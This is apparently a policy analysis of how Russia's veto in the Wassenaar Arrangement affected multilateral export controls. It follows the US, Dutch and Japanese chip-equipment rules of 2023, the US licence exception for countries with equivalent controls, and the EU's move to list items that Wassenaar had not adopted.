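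*EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, published by the Dutch industry network Holland High Tech, describes Wassenaar as having long been "at an impasse". That is true of the talks on quantum technology and chipmaking equipment, but not of the lists as a whole, since the members agreed to control new spacecraft and powder technology in 2024. Brockmann judged at the end of 2022 that the standoff had clearly not made the regimes' work impossible, and SIPRI still found incremental updates in 2025.

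The regime therefore stalled only in part. Its lists remained usable for the technology they already covered, but they fell behind on the technology that most concerned the members with the largest chip and quantum industries. The number of changes to the lists understates the damage, because a clarified entry for parachutes does not make up for a missing one on machines for making advanced chips.

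### Russia's reasons

Russia's reasons for objecting are much harder to document. The chairs mention no objections in their statements, and neither Brockmann nor Brockmann and Héau report any Russian explanation for a veto. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials in Washington, The Hague and Brussels who wanted the controls that Russia opposed. Any account of Russia's motives has to be inferred from its interests and pattern of behaviour.

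Russia probably blocked new entries partly because of the sanctions imposed after the invasion. The United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine relied partly on the regimes' control lists to decide which dual-use goods to withhold from Russia, so Moscow probably saw approving a new entry as helping to extend the sanctions against itself. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because those governments could ban sales of any item to Russia whether or not Wassenaar had listed it.

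A veto can help Russia more in countries that copy the Arrangement's lists without being members, because Russian buyers can try to get unlisted items there. Blocking controls on chipmaking equipment also helps China, the main target of the American measures, and does Russia little harm. Or Russia may have withheld its consent so that it could trade it for something else. The published evidence does not favour one of these explanations over the others.

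Russia still accepted some changes of military relevance in the first year of the war: new controls on submarine motors and supersonic flight, and revisions to the entry for equipment that jams satellite navigation. The chair did not say whether the updates made existing controls stricter or looser, and some of them may have suited Russian exporters.

Other members also caused some of the disruption. Russia held the rotating chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime when it invaded Ukraine, and most members stopped cooperating with it on activities such as visits to non-members. Russia continued the visits with little Western participation, leading one to Belarus on 2 and 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, and later ones to the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan. The regime's technical experts kept meeting throughout.

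### How the other regimes fared

The other three regimes provide a rough comparison, because Russia belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Australia Group. If Russia's presence were enough to stop a regime from updating its lists, the Australia Group should have updated its lists more than the other two after 2022.

The table compares the years since the invasion with 2018. The 2018 entries come from the *Summary of Proposals to Amend Council Regulation (EU) No. 428/2009 for 2019* (2019), and most of the 2024 entries come from the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Both summaries describe changes to the EU's control list and cite the regime documents behind those changes.

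| Year | Missile Technology Control Regime (Russia a member) | Nuclear Suppliers Group (Russia a member) | Australia Group (Russia not a member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Two revised lists | No recorded changes | No recorded changes |
| 2022 | A few editorial changes and clarifications | Two small technical changes | Four marine toxins added, cholera toxin removed |
| 2023 | Changes adopted | Three heavy-water processes added, several entries adjusted | One chemical precursor added, one entry adjusted |
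| 2024 | Revised list in March | Revised dual-use list in July | No revised list cited |
| 2025 | Not among the regimes behind the EU's update | Changes adopted | Changes adopted |

The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, made modest changes to its lists in most years, much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had Russia as a member throughout. For 2024, when the Commission complained of Russia's behaviour, the EU's guide cites revised lists for the other three regimes but none for the Australia Group. The group also made no changes in 2018, so a year without changes is not unusual for it. It updated its lists again at its June 2026 plenary (Australia Group, 2026).

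This comparison gives some reason to doubt that Russia has prevented many routine changes, but it cannot show how many chip controls Wassenaar would have adopted without Russia. The Australia Group covers chemicals, toxins, disease agents and the equipment for handling them, and has no dispute like the one over chipmaking machines, which are very valuable commercially and which the United States wants to keep from China. The nuclear and missile regimes also cover narrower fields, and Russia, as a nuclear power with its own missile industry, has an interest in keeping other countries from catching up in them. The regimes also do not publish comparable figures for proposals, so a short list of changes could mean that members blocked many proposals or made few.

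The regimes differ more clearly in their politics. The Australia Group can criticise Russia in its statements. It strongly condemned Russia's actions in 2022, and in 2026 its members voiced concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The missile and nuclear regimes failed to agree on any public statement from their plenaries in 2022 or 2023. They also struggled to choose chairs. Brockmann and Héau found that only a few states seemed acceptable to Russia as chairs, and Brazil chaired both regimes for much of the same period.

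Part of this contrast comes from the rules, because a rival member has fewer opportunities to obstruct when a procedure does not need fresh agreement every year. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group, so the group's members have no yearly appointment to fight over. Wassenaar's chair can report on the plenary without a text that every member has approved, which is why Wassenaar could publish results in 2022 when the other two regimes with Russian members could not. Wassenaar also did better than those two in filling its chair. Italy, Japan and South Korea, which have all joined sanctions against Russia, followed India in the role.

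### Delays with other causes

Several subjects on which Wassenaar stalled were difficult before Russia became hostile. In 2022 the members were considering controls on quantum technologies, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), communications interception and the jamming of drones. Brockmann expected these to take more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". Thresholds for emerging technologies are hard to set because they can become outdated within a few years. Quantum computers were improving quickly, and engineers did not yet agree on how best to measure them.

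Such a delay can end, as it did for additive manufacturing. Two years after Brockmann's assessment, the members agreed to control technology for producing the metal alloy powders used in high-performance 3D printers, even though Russia was still a member and could have blocked the decision. Some of what looked like deadlock in 2022 may therefore have been slow technical work.

Because the timetable is yearly, a proposal that fails to win agreement in one round usually has to wait twelve months for the next, whether the cause is a Russian objection or a disputed number. Under the unwritten three-year limit, sponsors who first proposed a text in March 2022 would have had to withdraw and rewrite it after the 2024 round. An observer who sees the same subject return year after year cannot tell whether Russia objected, members disputed a number, or the time limit forced a rewrite.

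Russia may not always have been alone in objecting. Brockmann and Héau write that "one or a small number of participating states" were blocking consensus on the choice of chairs across the regimes. Argentina and Brazil, which led the nuclear and missile regimes in 2023, both stressed that controls should not hold back countries' technological and industrial development. Their statements show that doubts about stricter controls extended beyond Russia, though neither amounts to a veto.

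Admissions are the clearest example of a problem that began before the invasion. Wassenaar last admitted a member in 2017, when India joined. Every year since 2022, the chairs have recorded that members reviewed current applications, but the membership has stayed at 42. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted nobody since 2013, and the missile regime nobody since 2016. Even the Australia Group, where Russia has no vote, last admitted a member in 2018.

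Cyprus and Montenegro are still outside Wassenaar. Cyprus is the only EU country that is not a member. Russia could block its admission, but so could Türkiye, a member that does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Montenegro joined NATO in 2017, which gives Russia a reason to oppose its admission. The chairs do not name applicants or objectors in their statements, so the statements do not show who has kept either country out.

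Both countries have meanwhile declared themselves "adherents" of a regime, which commits them to follow its guidelines and control lists without being members. Cyprus did this with the missile regime in 2023, and Montenegro and Albania did it with the Australia Group in 2025. Adherents get briefings and some access to meetings, but no vote. Adherence therefore extends a regime's rules to another country without adding a government that can block later changes.

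### What the members keep confidential

The Arrangement publishes the changes its members adopt but not the proposals they reject. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many proposals Russia opposed, or whether it refused outright, asked for a different threshold or offered to drop its objection in exchange for something else. Even the confidential files do not record proposals that governments held back for fear of a veto.

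The most useful missing figure is the share of proposals that passed in each year since the invasion. Griffiths put it at about 52 per cent for 2019, but the chairs' statements contain no comparable figure for later years. With it, an outsider could roughly estimate how often Russia blocked proposals that every other member accepted. If the other 41 members were as agreeable as in 2019 and each member's objections were independent, about 53 per cent of proposals would be acceptable to all 41. An overall pass rate of 27 per cent would then imply that Russia accepted about half of those, while a rate close to 50 per cent would mean that it blocked very few.

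Even with that estimate, outsiders could tell little about the importance of the proposals Russia blocked, because the Arrangement keeps the rejected texts and the members' reasons confidential.

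## Did Russia's veto cause the American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls of 2023?

Russia's veto probably did not cause these controls, though it affected their legal form. The United States wanted to stop China from making advanced chips, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to help. Wassenaar could not have blocked sales to China even without Russia, because its members agree only on which items need a licence, and each decides whom to sell to. The veto mattered more to the two allies, which usually took their control lists from the regimes. Because Russia could block additions to those lists, they wrote national lists instead.

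### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the equipment rules aimed to keep Chinese firms from making logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better, short-term memory of the 18-nanometre generation or better, and storage chips with at least 128 layers.

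The rules treated two groups of machines differently. Eleven types of machine are useful only for advanced chips, and selling one to anybody in China now required a licence. Chinese-owned companies could expect a refusal, while officials would decide case by case for factories owned by companies from trusted countries. The second group, a longer list of general-purpose machines that can make both old and new chips, needed a licence only if the factory buying them made advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, therefore lost access to both groups for its 14-nanometre plants but could still buy the general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre ones.

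A Wassenaar entry could not make these distinctions, because it describes an item, not the buyer's nationality or what else the buyer's factory makes.

The United States consulted its allies but acted alone at first. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies, expecting controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Neither reason involves Russia. *Towards a Chip-Alliance?*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, likewise attributes the rules to a perceived urgent need to contain China's technological rise.

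### Why three countries were enough

American firms were the only or main suppliers of several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for deposition (adding thin layers of material) and etching (removing it). Dutch and Japanese companies led in lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto the silicon. Together they had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. The most advanced Chinese lithography company was more than 15 years behind them.

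Three governments could therefore deny China most of the machines it needed for advanced chips. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, they were a "coalition of the willing" large enough to succeed.

The United States could not have sustained the controls alone for long. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had not competed with American ones in some types of equipment because the research was too expensive for the likely sales. With American firms shut out of China, their Dutch and Japanese rivals could have had that market to themselves, which might have made the investment worthwhile. The United States would then have lost revenue and strengthened its competitors without holding China back.

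Washington therefore wanted its allies to promise that their firms would not sell China replacements for the American machines and would stop selling it advanced lithography machines. It obtained both promises in late January 2023, according to CSIS's sources. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding", because the governments had not settled all the details. The governments published nothing, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely, so CSIS had to infer most of the other terms from the American rules, Dutch law and the companies' market positions.

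CSIS argued that Germany, which makes key components for the machines, and South Korea, which has a small equipment industry, also needed to join, because three countries would not be enough indefinitely.

### What the Netherlands and Japan adopted

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her country's controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). Japan published its rules in May and the Netherlands at the end of June.

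| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 7 October 2022 | 23 May 2023 | 30 June 2023 |
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Equipment covered | 11 types of machine for advanced chips, and other machines if the buyer's factory makes such chips | 23 items, including lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning machines | Six items, with their software and technology |
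| Destination | China | All countries | All countries outside the EU |

The Dutch ministerial order that created the controls, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), lists the six Dutch items. The most important is a class of lithography machine made by the Dutch company ASML. Three others are types of deposition equipment. The last two are pellicles, the thin films that protect the patterned masks in the most advanced lithography machines, and the equipment for making pellicles.

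Wassenaar already controlled some lithography machines, and the Dutch entry extended that control with a small technical change. Both use the same formula to estimate the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = wavelength of the light × *K* / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *K* is a constant that the officials who write the entry choose. A machine needs a licence if the result is 45 nanometres or less. ASML's immersion machines, which place water between the lens and the silicon, use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. Wassenaar set *K* at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres, so its entry did not cover these machines. The Dutch set *K* at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres, so their entry covers them. Older "dry" machines have an aperture of about 0.93, and neither entry covers them.

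The Dutch then narrowed the entry to machines that can align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. Schreinemacher's March letter, sent before the government published this limit, referred only to the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML took this to mean its NXT:2000i and later models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer*, and expected no material effect on its finances. The government expected only 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

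The Netherlands did not need anyone's consent to impose its 2023 chip controls. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted items for reasons of public security. Some of the allied governments Reinsch described in 2000 lacked this power.

### Evidence that the veto mattered

Schreinemacher linked the national controls to Russia. In the letter where she predicted a Russian block in Wassenaar, she wrote that the government would prefer to act multilaterally, because that is most effective, but would create a national list in parallel to bring the technology under control as soon as possible.

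Japan's new rules also suggest that the deadlock in Wassenaar affected how the allies acted. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal, describes them as a departure from Japan's practice of controlling only items the multilateral regimes had listed. Under that practice, Japan would normally have waited for Wassenaar to list the items first.

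Some Americans had also given up on the regime. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told a Commerce Department advisory committee that she did not expect Wassenaar to adapt to emerging technologies, especially while Russia still had a vote. She wanted a different small group of countries for each technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can’t ‘Adapt’ to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*. But she also wanted to ban exports of some technologies to China, because exporters could no longer tell which Chinese buyers had military links. She would have had to pursue that ban outside Wassenaar even if Russia had not been a member.

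CSIS went further and wrote that Russia had made clear it would veto any proposed reform of the existing list. That was too broad, because Russia had accepted changes in at least eleven areas in December 2022, though it may have been right about chips. The Dutch minister had only promised to submit a proposal, so anyone who spoke of a veto was still predicting one, but an expected veto can change a government's plans as much as an actual one.

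### Evidence for other causes

The Dutch had begun restricting chipmaking equipment well before Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2019 they stopped granting licences to export extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, to China. These machines were already on the Wassenaar control list, so the government could refuse a sale without a new entry. In December 2020 the cabinet adopted a special policy for chip technology, which Schreinemacher later described to parliament in the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). The policy aimed to prevent undesirable uses such as military ones, to avoid strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

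The veto also does not easily explain the timing of the Dutch decision. Russia could block additions throughout 2022, yet the Dutch announced no new controls that year. In her letter of 1 December, Schreinemacher called the American measures unilateral and said that the Netherlands was discussing with Washington how to limit their unintended effects on competition. A week later, after a confidential briefing for members of parliament, the government told them that its policy had not changed. Over the next three months, Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited President Biden at the White House, the three governments reached their understanding, and Dutch policy changed.

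The Dutch had commercial reasons to hesitate. ASMI, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, earned 16 per cent of its revenue in China and expected the American restrictions to affect 40 per cent of those sales, or about 6 per cent of its total revenue. The Diplomat (2023) reported these figures and quoted Schreinemacher as saying that the Netherlands would not copy the American controls and would probably introduce restrictions based on its own assessments.

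The Dutch order was more than a concession to American pressure. It covered a few products in which Dutch firms had a unique position, and the minister justified it on security grounds. She also acknowledged that talks with international partners had helped show that national measures were necessary. American pressure explains the timing of the order better than Russia's veto does, because the pressure increased in the months before the decision while the veto stayed the same.

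Wassenaar could not have given the United States what it wanted, which is the most important evidence against the veto as a cause. Under its founding document, the Arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. Adding a machine to the control list would have required the Dutch and Japanese governments to license its export, but they could still have approved every sale to China. Both had told Washington around 2000 that they would allow such sales. To prevent a repeat, Washington needed a promise about how its allies would treat Chinese buyers, and it would have had to negotiate that separately even if every member had agreed to list the machines.

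### What became of the Dutch proposal

Wassenaar keeps proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell when the Netherlands submitted its text, whether it changed the wording, or who objected. Later documents show that the proposal for the lithography machines had not succeeded by November 2025.

In November 2024 the Dutch government was still trying to embed the controls "as much as possible" at the European and multilateral levels, according to its next letter, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024). Reinette Klever, by then the minister, told parliament that geopolitical developments had made it hard to reach consensus in the regimes.

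The European route worked first. On 23 May 2025 all EU member states told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet added some of these items to its list, and put those items on the EU list under codes numbered in the 500s.

Five of the six Dutch items from 2023 moved to the 500 series on 15 November 2025, some with revised wording. A conversion table in the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows that they include the lithography machines. The sixth item, equipment for making pellicles, was already missing from the revised national list in the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), which took effect that April. The government did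 not explain why.

The minister had doubted in 2023 that the other EU states would follow quickly. Few of them made such equipment, so most had no immediate reason to license it, and no country had yet used the provision that lets one member state adopt another's national controls. The Dutch controls took just over two years to become EU controls.

### Wassenaar without Russia

The European decision gives some idea of what Wassenaar might have done if Russia had not been a member. Twenty-six of the other 41 members belong to the EU, and all 26 had accepted the controls by May 2025. The United States and Japan had their own controls on similar equipment. The votes of the remaining 13 members are harder to predict. South Korea's companies had large chip factories in China that depended on imported machines, and Argentina had voiced doubts about stricter controls in 2023. Either country might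 have objected or asked for a narrower entry.

The EU states might also have been less willing in 2023 than in 2025, when the Dutch had spent two years persuading them. The rough calculation from the 2019 pass rate gives an average proposal about an even chance of being acceptable to all 41. The sponsors could have tried again each year, so the lithography entry would probably have passed eventually, but nobody could have counted on it passing in the first round.

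Even if the members had agreed at the first opportunity, the regime would have been too slow for the United States. They would not have adopted a text proposed in March 2023 until their December plenary, three months after the Dutch order took effect. Other European countries would have waited longer, because the EU did not publish its update for the regimes' 2023 decisions until November 2024. Washington had acted in October 2022 because Chinese firms were already stockpiling, and a year of negotiations among 41 governments would have given those firms more time to stockpile.

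Without Russia's veto, the United States would probably still have acted alone in 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023. Those two countries would probably still have adopted national controls that summer, and Wassenaar might have listed the same machines a year or more later. The main difference would have been that the controls spread to more countries, because a Wassenaar entry would have committed all the members and given the countries outside the regime that copy its lists a text to adopt.

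A working regime might even have delayed the Dutch controls, because a government that preferred multilateral action could have asked Washington to wait for the December plenary. But Russia was likely to block the proposal, so the plenary would not have been a convincing reason for delay. This is speculation, since no published document shows that the Dutch considered waiting.

### Why only the American rules name China

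The Dutch and Japanese rules require a licence whatever the destination, even though the governments adopted them after months of talks about China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the Japanese documents, notes that much of the press had expected rules aimed at China. Klever told the Dutch parliament that the Dutch measure was "country-neutral", like all the country's export controls.

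A government can treat a country differently without naming it in its rules. Dutch exporters must state the destination and end user when they apply for a licence, and officials consider both, along with the product's properties and possible uses. They can approve a machine for a factory in Taiwan and refuse the same machine to one in China. They may also decide in advance to refuse most applications for China, and CSIS noted that the Dutch might never publish such a decision. The United States, by contrast, states in its rules that Chinese-owned companies should expect a refusal.

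The neutral wording also gave China less of a pretext to retaliate. The allies feared retaliation because China had punished other countries with trade restrictions before. But the wording did not hide the controls' purpose, and the day after Schreinemacher's letter, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the Netherlands of interfering in normal trade between Dutch and Chinese companies.

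Neutral entries are also easier for other governments to adopt. The EU and Wassenaar lists describe items rather than buyers, so the Dutch could propose their text for both without asking other members to agree on a China policy. A German or Spanish minister who did not want to join an American campaign could still accept that advanced chipmaking machines should need a licence.

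## How have members adopted the controls that Russia blocks?

Most governments that wanted the blocked controls have stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and written those controls into their own laws in similar words. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 were early examples. By the end of 2024 a dozen more members had at least some matching controls, and the United States had begun to waive its licence requirements for countries whose controls were equivalent to its own. In 2025 the European Union put items not adopted by Wassenaar on a common list for all its member states.

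Under a policy called "Wassenaar minus one," the other members would adopt the controls that Russia blocks in the Arrangement. American and EU officials discussed it in January 2024 at the Trade and Technology Council, their forum for coordinating economic policy, but did not decide whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. In CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch, the former official who testified to the Senate in 2000, compare three ways to do this. The other members could expel Russia, found a new regime, or keep the current one and adopt matching controls outside it.

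### Expelling Russia

Expelling Russia would require its consent. Junusova and Reinsch expect Russia to refuse and to remain a member, because membership gives it international standing and lets it veto proposals that might harm its interests. They also warn that trying to force Russia out could alienate other members and result in a "minus several" coalition. India and Türkiye, whose participation they count among the regime's strengths, have not joined the Western sanctions against Russia. There are few precedents in other organisations, though the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

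### Founding a new regime

About three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a detailed case in the trade journal WorldECR (2022) for a core group of "techno-democracies" to found a fifth regime alongside the existing four. They argued partly that Russia could obstruct the three regimes it belonged to. But they also thought those regimes' mandates were too narrow even without Russia. They wanted controls that would also counter China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, secure supply chains, and stop governments from using commercial technology to abuse human rights.

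American officials had previously asked allies to adopt controls beyond the regimes' lists, and the allies had replied that their laws did not allow it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, those allies restricted exports of many unlisted goods to Russia and Belarus within weeks. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that governments could change their laws. They saw an opportunity to make the cooperation permanent and feared that it would otherwise fade.

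The proof was weaker than it looked, because most allies still had no general power to impose export controls outside the regimes. *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from Wolf's February 2023 Senate testimony, acknowledged that they had "to shoehorn" the new controls into their sanctions laws. They could not easily impose similar controls on China.

Under the 2022 proposal, the founding governments would first sign a document recording the controls on Russia they had already agreed. They would then write a charter and quickly adopt a first joint control to show that the regime worked. Wolf and Weinstein suggested restricting exports of unlisted items to military users in countries under arms embargoes, since several allies already had such rules. Each member would need the legal power to control unlisted items and to treat named countries differently,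 and would have to spend more on its export control agency. In return, members would face fewer licence requirements for trade with one another, and most American rules on goods made abroad would no longer apply to their exports.

Wolf reported in 2023 that the policy community generally liked the idea of a new regime, but most people who replied to him gave reasons not to pursue it. They said that officials were already stretched by the controls on Russia, and that nobody had settled which technologies the regime would cover or which countries would found it. Governments that depended on trade with China feared retaliation, and some foreign commentators thought it best to let the United States restrict its own companies so that competitors elsewhere could take their business. Others expected any consensus to fade and preferred separate deals for each technology. Wolf considered these concerns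 valid but thought they could be overcome. He had also heard that governments should reform Wassenaar instead. This is the least convincing objection, because Russia could veto the reform.

Junusova and Reinsch object that dissolving Wassenaar could undermine domestic laws in the many countries that rely on its dual-use lists. That is a good argument against replacing Wassenaar, but Wolf and Weinstein proposed to keep it. A more serious difficulty is that European governments were wary of a regime that explicitly targeted China, because they expected Beijing to treat it as a provocation. Countering China was one of the main purposes of the 2022 proposal. A regime limited to the items Russia blocks would have been easier for Europeans to accept, but governments could get much the same result by matching their national lists, without negotiating a charter.

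### Matching national lists

Governments that match their controls agree on the wording of an entry, and each puts it into national law. A government that objects can leave the item off its own list but cannot stop the others. This matters because Russia may not be the only member blocking additions in Wassenaar; the law firm Covington writes that "a few other States" have also vetoed them since 2022. It describes a group including Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy that worked with the United States on the kind of common entries they would previously have negotiated in Wassenaar.

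The table gives dates from Junusova and Reinsch's timeline of national controls announced or adopted in 2024.

| Country | Date in 2024 | Technology named |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 February | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| Britain | 11 March | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| Canada | 19 June | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| Italy | 1 July | Semiconductors, quantum technology |
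| Japan | 8 September | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| Norway | 3 October | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Spain and Australia also changed their rules that August, and Finland's new export control law took effect in September. The British date is when ministers laid *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) before Parliament. They came into force on 1 April.

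These governments presented their lists as a supplement to the regime. Japan used that word, and Britain wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system". Norway stressed that controls work only if as many countries as possible introduce the same ones.

Some industry groups also wanted governments to act together. The German engineering association VDMA asked Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish associations, one for technology firms and one for defence firms, preferred a separate EU regime. Finland's main employers' federation complained that the deadlock had led to more uncoordinated national decisions. For a company with factories in several countries, differing national lists can be more trouble than a strict common list.

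### The American rule of September 2024

The United States built its own system around these national lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), published on 6 September, added 18 entries to the American control list and revised nine. These entries cover quantum computers and their parts, some chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers, and technology for coating the heat-resistant ceramics used in jet engines and missiles.

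The rule first requires a licence to export any of these items to any country, including allies. The Bureau justified the requirement by citing both national security and regional stability. It would normally cite only national security for an item with conventional military uses, because the members of a regime would have agreed to control it, but no regime had agreed to control these items. Covington suggests that the Bureau also cited regional stability because this makes the items "critical technologies" under American investment law, so the government can examine foreign investments in companies that make them.

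The rule creates an exemption called License Exception Implemented Export Controls, or IEC. An exporter may ship an item without a licence if the destination country has an equivalent control on that item. The Bureau decides which controls are equivalent and lists them in a table by item and country. It updates the table as other governments change their laws.

If a country is not in the table for an item, the exporter must apply for a licence. Officials presume they will approve sales to a group of friendly countries, which includes most Wassenaar members but not Russia, and refuse sales to another group, which includes China. They decide on sales to the remaining countries case by case.

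Suppose an American company makes a refrigerator for quantum computers. It provides 700 milliwatts of cooling for a week at 0.1 kelvin, a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. Superconducting quantum chips need temperatures this low, and larger machines generally need more cooling power. The refrigerator falls under entry 3A904, which covers systems that provide at least 600 milliwatts at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours.

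The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows that Germany was an eligible destination for this entry from the first day, so the company could ship to a laboratory in Munich without a licence. France was not eligible in that version of the table, dated 2 December 2024, so the company had to apply for a licence to ship the same refrigerator to Paris, but could expect to get one. A sale to Beijing also needed a licence, which officials would probably refuse.

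For a close ally, the exemption mainly saves paperwork and delay. France already had national controls on quantum technology, and American firms could ship complete quantum computers there without a licence. But the Bureau treats each entry separately, so matching one American control does not exempt a country from the others.

| Item | Germany | France | Japan | Eligible countries other than the US |
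|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Two types of chip-etching equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| Metal 3D printers | No | No | No | 5 |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | No | No | No | 5 |

All 14 countries in the December 2024 table are Wassenaar members. Five of them, Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, were eligible for every item. Another 26 members, not counting Russia and the United States, were eligible for none. They included South Korea, a major chip producer. "Wassenaar minus one" was therefore missing 27 members, including Russia, although the 15 countries taking part, including the United States, included most of the leading makers of chipmaking equipment.

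The Bureau of Industry and Security could update its table of eligible destinations much faster than Wassenaar can update a list. Japan expanded its controls on 8 September 2024, and Finland's law took effect on 15 September. Two days later, the Bureau added Finland and extended Japan's eligibility (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). Norway introduced its controls in early October and became eligible on 1 November.

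The participating governments also agreed on how to define an advanced quantum computer, a technical question that had been difficult in Wassenaar. The American entry starts at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It considers both the number of qubits and the error rate of a standard operation, so a machine with more qubits can fall under the control even if its error rate is higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits.

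The United States relaxed the rule for foreign citizens working in the country. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. More than half of American degrees in quantum information science go to temporary residents, and the Bureau expected a licence requirement for researchers from countries such as China to do devastating harm to progress in the field. So it let employers share the quantum technology with these researchers without individual licences, provided the employers report on it every year. For gate-all-around transistors, a similar permission covered people from those countries only if their company already employed them when the rule took effect.

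Junusova and Reinsch see two weaknesses in this approach. Governments need to know which companies currently make the technology, or they may leave out an important supplier. And if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to applying its own rules to goods made abroad. The experts they cite still expect licensing exemptions of this kind to be the future of export controls, and regard the system as a multilateral regime in practice. The United States has not abandoned Wassenaar, because American law requires it to try to add these items to the regime's list.

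### From national lists to an EU list

Companies could avoid national controls inside the European Union because goods move freely between member states. A company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. Junusova and Reinsch report that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice-president for trade, gave this as a reason for a single set of EU controls.

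The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state adopt another's national controls. The Commission publishes the national lists together, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that it issued a new compilation in July 2026. But this power was only a partial remedy, because each government chooses whether to use it and controls may still differ between member states.

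Only an entry in Annex I, the EU's common control list, applies automatically in all 27 countries. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission asked for a way to list items that some regime members had blocked but the others supported. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* notes that the white paper identified Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation as a possible way to do this. EU ministers were more tentative that May, calling for "further analysis" of an act that would allow new items to be added temporarily.

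Article 17(1) lets the Commission update Annex I by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council of member governments. Either can object within two months. The Commission may make changes that conform to the commitments member states "have accepted as members" of the export control regimes. In a normal year, Wassenaar adopts an amendment and the Commission copies it into the annex.

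In 2025 the European Commission also relied on the notice of 23 May, in which all the member states said they had accepted extra controls. It sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts a week later and adopted the regulation on 8 September. Neither institution objected. Regulation 2025/2003 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, less than six months after the notice.

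The EU used the same route again in 2026. Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the software company AEB. It reflected the regimes' 2025 decisions and further commitments by the member states. The new chipmaking entries cover equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Commission also expanded the controls on integrated circuits and added semiconductor power switches and a type of rotary encoder, a sensor that measures how far a shaft has turned.

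A common list can also protect individual countries. Holland High Tech describes the EU's step as a way to keep member states from having to face the kind of pressure Washington put on the Netherlands alone. The step also gives the Commission a larger role in decisions that national governments used to make themselves.

### What the 500 series marks

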